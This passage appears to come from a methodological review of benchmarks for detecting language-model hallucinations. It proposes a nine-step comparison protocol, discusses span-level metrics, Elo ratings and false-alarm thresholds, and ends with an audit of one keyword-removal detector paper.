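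Dong and colleagues tried to reduce such misunderstandings by having authors state in advance what their code should reproduce and within what tolerance. At STAI-X 2026, a small conference, an agent checked 133 tables and figures from 36 papers, and people reviewed every complaint before it reached the authors. The agent failed to reproduce 85 of the results, but 68 of these failures led to no request to the authors, for example because the data were private or the full experiment was too long to run. The other 17 failures and 3 of the 48 successful checks led to requests for clarification or repair. The authors answered all 20 requests, and the reviewers closed every one, although some results remained unverified.

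## What a credible comparison requires

Most of the failures found so far have known remedies, which together make a protocol of nine steps:

| Step | Failure it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| State the kind of error and the unit judged | Comparing scores from different tasks | A narrower claim |
| Have the tested model write the answers | Detectors that only recognise false answers written to order | New labels for every model |
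| Check the marking against people and average several judges | Marking errors that favour one detector | Hours of human work |
| Score controls that use only text, length or task type | Credit for shortcuts | Almost none |
| Give every method the same tuning budget on separate data | Leads that come from tuning one side | More computation |
| Test on data and models not used for tuning | Methods that suit only one dataset | More labelled sets, usually lower scores |
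| Report paired intervals over repeated runs | Leads due to chance | Several times the computation |
| Report computing cost | Small gains bought with a great deal of computation | Very little |
| Release answers, labels and scores | Mistakes that outsiders cannot find | Storage and licences |

Several teams have proposed parts of this protocol, and some of their recommendations conflict.

### Defining the error

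Belikova and Rykov give the most detailed scheme for the first step, describing a benchmark by its provenance, typology and granularity. Provenance is how the errors arose. They may be natural, synthetic or in between, as in PsiloQA, whose makers withheld the passage a model needed and let it make its own mistakes. Typology is which kinds of error the labels distinguish. HaluEval has only a yes-or-no label, whereas RAGTruth distinguishes statements that contradict the source from those that are absent from it. Granularity is the unit judged, which may be a response, a span of text or a single claim.

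A credible comparison treats a score as a property of the detector and the benchmark together, partly because a detector's output often has to be converted before the benchmark can score it. Suppose a detector checks ten claims in a response and finds one false. One conversion rule flags the whole response, while another gives it a risk of 0.1. The choice of rule can change the detector's rank even though its verdicts on the claims stay the same.

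Span-level scores add another choice, because people disagree about where an error begins and ends. If a response gives a wrong year, one annotator may mark only the year and another the whole phrase around it. Belikova and Rykov propose Span Coverage F1, which accepts a predicted span if it lies entirely inside a marked one. With $P_{\text{cov}}$ the share of predicted spans that do so, and $R_{\text{cov}}$ the share of marked spans that contain a prediction, the score is

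$$\frac{2P_{\text{cov}}R_{\text{cov}}}{P_{\text{cov}}+R_{\text{cov}}}.$$

They tested it on 154 English model outputs that several people had annotated. They treated each annotator's marks in turn as a detector's prediction and compared them with a reference, which was either the text that a majority of the other annotators had marked or all the text that any of the others had marked. The last column gives the result of predicting a single character inside each marked span.

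| Measure | Majority reference | Combined reference | One character per span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Character overlap | 0.561 | 0.462 | 0.031 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

The same human marks score from 0.071 to 0.750 depending on the measure, so a span-level result means little unless the measure is named. As the last column shows, a detector can get a perfect score on the new measure while covering only 3.1% of the marked text. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting it alongside a measure of overlap.

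### Answers and marks

Having the tested model write its own answers is easy, but strong models make few mistakes. If a model is wrong on 5% of the questions, collecting 250 wrong answers takes about 5,000 questions. Harder questions reduce the number of questions needed, but they also change the mix of errors.

LLM judges can mark all these answers cheaply. People need to mark only a random sample, large enough to show whether the judges make mistakes more often on answers that a detector rates as risky. This is the pattern that can change the ranking of detectors, and an overall agreement rate would not reveal it.

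Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest avoiding judges where possible by using tasks whose outputs can be checked exactly. They used programming problems with unit tests from BigCodeBench and the constrained writing tasks in COLLIE. This keeps a judge's biases out of the labels, but a bug in a program is a different kind of error from a false claim about history, and the best detector for one may be poor at the other.

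They also propose two tests that don't require grading the model's answers. One checks whether a detector gives higher scores to unanswerable questions. The other shuffles increasing numbers of words in a passage and checks whether the scores rise. Both measure how a detector reacts to unusual input, which is only indirectly related to error, since a model may still answer correctly from a partly shuffled passage. Answer length did very well on the shuffling test, so that test needs its own length control.

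### Controls, tuning and new data

A length baseline, a rule based on task type and a classifier that uses only the text take minutes to run. Dubanowska and colleagues include such simple rules in their evaluation guidelines and add a linear probe on the model's activations. A complicated method that uses activations should at least beat that probe.

Another of their guidelines is that a detector that supposedly reads a model's internal representation of truth should give opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation, and the same verdict on "A and B are not both true" as on "A is false or B is false". Dubanowska and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAPLMA failed this kind of test, with negating the test sentences reducing its accuracy to chance. The test is less suitable for detectors of uncertainty, because a model can be equally unsure about a statement and its negation.

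Equal tuning is hard to define because methods differ in how many settings they have. Perplexity has none, while a probe has a layer, a learning rate and a regularisation strength. Giving each method 50 trials is a reasonable rule, as long as the count for the new method includes the versions its developers tried and dropped. Trials take little compute for probes, which can reuse stored activations, but changing the temperature for a sampling method means generating all the samples again.

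For the final test, Dubanowska and colleagues ask researchers to tune on one dataset and evaluate on another. They include unsupervised methods, because their settings may also suit only one dataset. Results on the original dataset are still worth reporting, since some users will have labelled answers from their own application.

### Intervals, computing cost and release

OpenHalDet gives separate intervals for some detectors' scores but no paired intervals for the differences between them. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.2 3B, MIND has an AUROC of 0.860 (95% interval 0.846 to 0.876) and perplexity has 0.831 (0.813 to 0.849). The intervals overlap slightly, but MIND's lead of 0.029 is about 2.4 standard errors even if the two scores are uncorrelated. These intervals reflect only the variation that comes from the choice of test questions, so a team also has to repeat its runs to measure how much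 the scores vary between them.

Li and colleagues also timed the detectors. Perplexity took 4.5 seconds per 100 examples and semantic entropy took 443.8, mostly to generate five more answers to each question. These times depend on which steps a team counts. SAR uses the same five extra answers, yet its listed time is 5.1 seconds, probably because the program reused stored samples. Semantic entropy probes trained on sampled answers took 452.9 seconds in total, but once trained they score an answer in under a millisecond if its activations are available. A useful report lists training time separately from the time needed for each new answer, and includes the time spent generating any extra answers.

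Releasing the answers, labels and scores lets others recalculate every AUROC, add a control or test one method's lead over another without running a model. These files take up a few megabytes for 10,000 answers. Activations need more space: Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 4,096 numbers, so one averaged vector per layer, at two bytes a number, takes 0.26 MB per answer, or 2.6 GB for 10,000. Storing the vectors for every token of 50-token answers would take about 130 GB. Some source datasets also have restrictive licences, and Li and colleagues provide scripts that process the original datasets instead of claiming the data as their own.

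### Where the proposed standards conflict

The four proposals overlap less than one might expect. None of them requires equal tuning budgets.

| Proposal | Main contribution | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Dubanowska and colleagues | Simple baselines, tests on a second dataset | How to mark answers |
| Ielanskyi and colleagues | Averaged judges, exact checks, Elo ranking | Computing cost |
| Li and colleagues | Shared answers and signals, cost measurements | Errors of the single judge |
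| Belikova and Rykov | Description of the benchmark, span measure | How to run the comparison |

The shared cache in OpenHalDet creates a conflict between equal treatment and faithful reimplementation. Because every detector reads the same stored answers, differences in generation cannot explain a lead. But the cache also fixes settings that are part of each method, such as the number of samples. A method designed for ten samples gets five, and its low score may be due to the cache. A team can avoid this by storing more than any method needs, for example twenty samples and several token positions, and letting each method use what its developers specified.

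OpenHalDet also trains and tests its probes on different parts of the same dataset, which Dubanowska and colleagues would not accept as evidence of general ability. A hospital with 2,000 labeled answers from its own system needs this kind of result, but a company with no labels needs to know how well a probe works on datasets it wasn't trained on. A paper that reports only one kind of result should limit its claim to users in that situation.

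The sharpest disagreement is over whether to publish one overall ranking. Ielanskyi and colleagues propose Elo, a rating system from chess. Every combination of tested model and dataset is a game, and the detector with the higher score wins. If two detectors have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the chance that A wins a game is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},$$

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Elo can compare detectors whose test sets only partly overlap. It also never averages AUROC scores from unlike datasets, which partly meets the objection from Belikova and Rykov that such scores are rarely comparable.

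Elo ignores the size of a win. Suppose detector A beats detector B by 0.01 AUROC on eight of twelve datasets and loses by 0.10 on the other four. Because A wins two-thirds of the comparisons, its Elo rating settles about 120 points above B's, although B's average AUROC is 0.027 higher. The ranking also depends on the choice of datasets. Adding five more trivia sets would raise the rating of every detector that is good at trivia.

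Ielanskyi and colleagues calculated separate ratings for question answering, constrained writing, code and different types of model. They concluded that no method suits every task, which weakens the case for relying on the overall rating. They also report that averaging over answer length hurts detectors almost everywhere except in the shuffling test. Yet in their results for question answering, length-normalised semantic entropy reached the top three more than four times as often as the ordinary version. Readers could resolve this discrepancy with the separate scores behind the ratings, but not with the ratings alone. It is safer to publish those scores first and offer any overall rating as a summary of them.

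### Equal AUROC, different usefulness

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a user has to choose one. Someone who sends every flagged answer to a human reviewer may tolerate a false-alarm rate of only 1%, meaning the detector flags 1% of correct answers.

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 wrong answers and 9,000 right ones, detector A scores 40% of the wrong answers above every right answer and ranks the rest at random. Detector B scores 40% of the right answers below every wrong answer and ranks the rest at random. Both have an AUROC of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70.

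| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught at a 1% false-alarm rate | 406 | 17 |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 82% | 16% |
| Right answers flagged in order to catch 95% of the wrong ones | 8,250 | 5,130 |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, A catches 24 times as many errors as B. A real detector like A might identify one kind of error very reliably, while one like B might identify easy questions that the model almost always answers correctly. If missing an error is very harmful, B is the better choice, because A would have to flag nearly every answer to catch 95% of the errors.

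Li and colleagues define a measure like the one in the last row, the false-alarm rate at which a detector catches 95% of the wrong answers, but they rank detectors by AUROC. On the 95% measure alone, B would look better and A's advantage would not be visible. Also reporting the share of errors caught at false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10% would show each detector's advantage.

Measuring a low false-alarm rate requires a large test set. If a threshold's true false-alarm rate is 1%, it will usually flag between one and ten of 500 right answers, so the measured rate could be between 0.2% and 2%. With 10,000 right answers, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. Researchers should also choose the threshold on separate data, as a user would have to.

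### Limits of a shared protocol

Detectors can overfit to a shared benchmark, as they can to any test set that is reused. Publishing the labels makes this worse, so the protocol's last step conflicts with the protocol's purpose. One compromise is to release most of the data and keep the rest hidden. The organisers would run submitted detectors on the hidden part and publish its labels when they replace it.

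Stored answers also become outdated. The main models in OpenHalDet are already far behind the leading systems, and newer models need new answers, which people must again mark. If three people each mark 2,000 answers at one minute per answer, one combination of model and dataset takes 100 hours of work, and four models on three datasets would take 1,200. Marking a sample of 300 answers per combination would reduce the total to 180 hours but make the check on the judges less precise.

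Small teams do not have the resources to carry out every step for every experiment. The controls, the paired intervals and the release of scores take so little work that leaving them out is hard to justify. Repeated runs and large human studies are more reasonable to expect of benchmarks that many papers will use.

### An audit of one recent paper

The keyword-removal detector from Tong and colleagues is a good test case because their September 2026 paper is unusually thorough. The method finds the most influential keyword by blanking out each two-word stretch of the prompt in turn and measuring how the model's preference between its answer and one alternative changes. It then deletes that keyword and repeats the scan. A logistic regression combines 127 features from this process, including activations for both answers.

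| Step | What the paper reports | What is missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Error and unit | Whole answers, with the shares of four kinds of error | Why the method does so well on TriviaQA |
| Origin of answers | Each tested model's own on three of four main sets | Llama wrote all the arithmetic answers, even for tests on Mistral and Qwen |
| Marking | Exact matching, so no LLM judge | A human check |
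| Controls | Random stretches of text, the preference between answers alone, activations without keyword removal | Length and text-only controls |
| Tuning | The same settings for every model and dataset | The origin of those settings, the baselines' tuning budget |
| New data and models | Tests on new topics and on a second dataset, three models | The full set of baselines on Mistral and Qwen |
| Intervals | Averages over three seeds | Intervals for the leads over baselines |
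| Computing cost | Times for three versions of the method | Times for the baselines |
| Release | Detailed settings | A link to code, answers, labels or scores |
| Fixed false-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | Errors caught at low false-alarm rates |

On the ScientistQA questions whose facts Llama 3.1 8B had learned, the best baseline without access to the scientists' profiles, a probe on the generated answer, had an AUROC of 0.730, compared with the method's headline 0.910. But one of the paper's own controls, a classifier that used activations for both answers without keyword removal, scored 0.894. Adding the effects of keyword removal on the activations raised the score to 0.910. The gain was similar on Mistral (0.018) and larger on Qwen (0.091). (The three gains average 0.042, but the paper gives the average as 0.091 in its table and 0.035 in its text.) So on Llama,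 keyword removal, the idea in the paper's title, contributes about 0.016 of the 0.180 lead, and most of the rest probably comes from giving the classifier activations for a second answer.

A confidence interval would matter for a gain as small as 0.016. With 1,077 questions, that gain is about 1.6 standard errors if the two classifiers' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and about 3.7 if the correlation is 0.9. Several questions concern the same person, which makes the true uncertainty somewhat larger.

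The TriviaQA result is the hardest to interpret. Tong and colleagues argue that their method works best when a misleading association causes a model to answer incorrectly even though it has learned the right answer. They classify only 11% of Llama's TriviaQA errors this way, compared with 57% on the known ScientistQA questions, yet the method scores higher on TriviaQA, at 0.949. This may be because Llama chose between the reference answer and a prepared wrong one, so a classifier could learn to recognize prepared wrong answers. A stricter version of the method that isn't given the alternative still scored 0.896, but the answer it classifies comes from the same pair. A text-only classifier trained on the same answers would show how much of the score could come from wording alone.

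The paper is strongest on data splits. When Tong and colleagues put all questions about a person in either the training set or the test set, their method beat a hidden-state probe by 0.143 on the known questions (0.908 against 0.765). When they split the questions at random, the lead fell to 0.013, mainly because the probe improved. On the full ScientistQA set, with the random split that the probe's developer used, the method scored 0.823 and the probe 0.818. Splitting by person better tests whether a detector works on unfamiliar people, and the method has a large advantage on that test. Someone who has labelled answers about the same people would gain little by using the method instead of the probe.

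The method also did well when trained on questions about scientists and tested on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, with an AUROC of 0.931 on Llama, compared with 0.753 for the best baseline. Those test questions have the same two-answer format as the training set. The method did worse when the format changed. When trained on TriviaQA and tested on DROP, a set of reading-comprehension questions, it scored 0.709 on Llama, compared with 0.919 when trained on DROP itself. The paper gives no baseline scores for that test, so it is unknown whether the method still beats the baselines.

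Tong and colleagues also report where their method loses. On arithmetic problems, SelfCheckGPT (0.790) and the hidden-state probe (0.806) beat it (0.747), and on ScientistQA, a fact-checker with access to the scientists' profiles beats it. Adding a text-only classifier on TriviaQA, and the classifier with both answers' activations as a baseline on every dataset, would best show what the keyword removal contributes. Neither addition would require new answers or labels.
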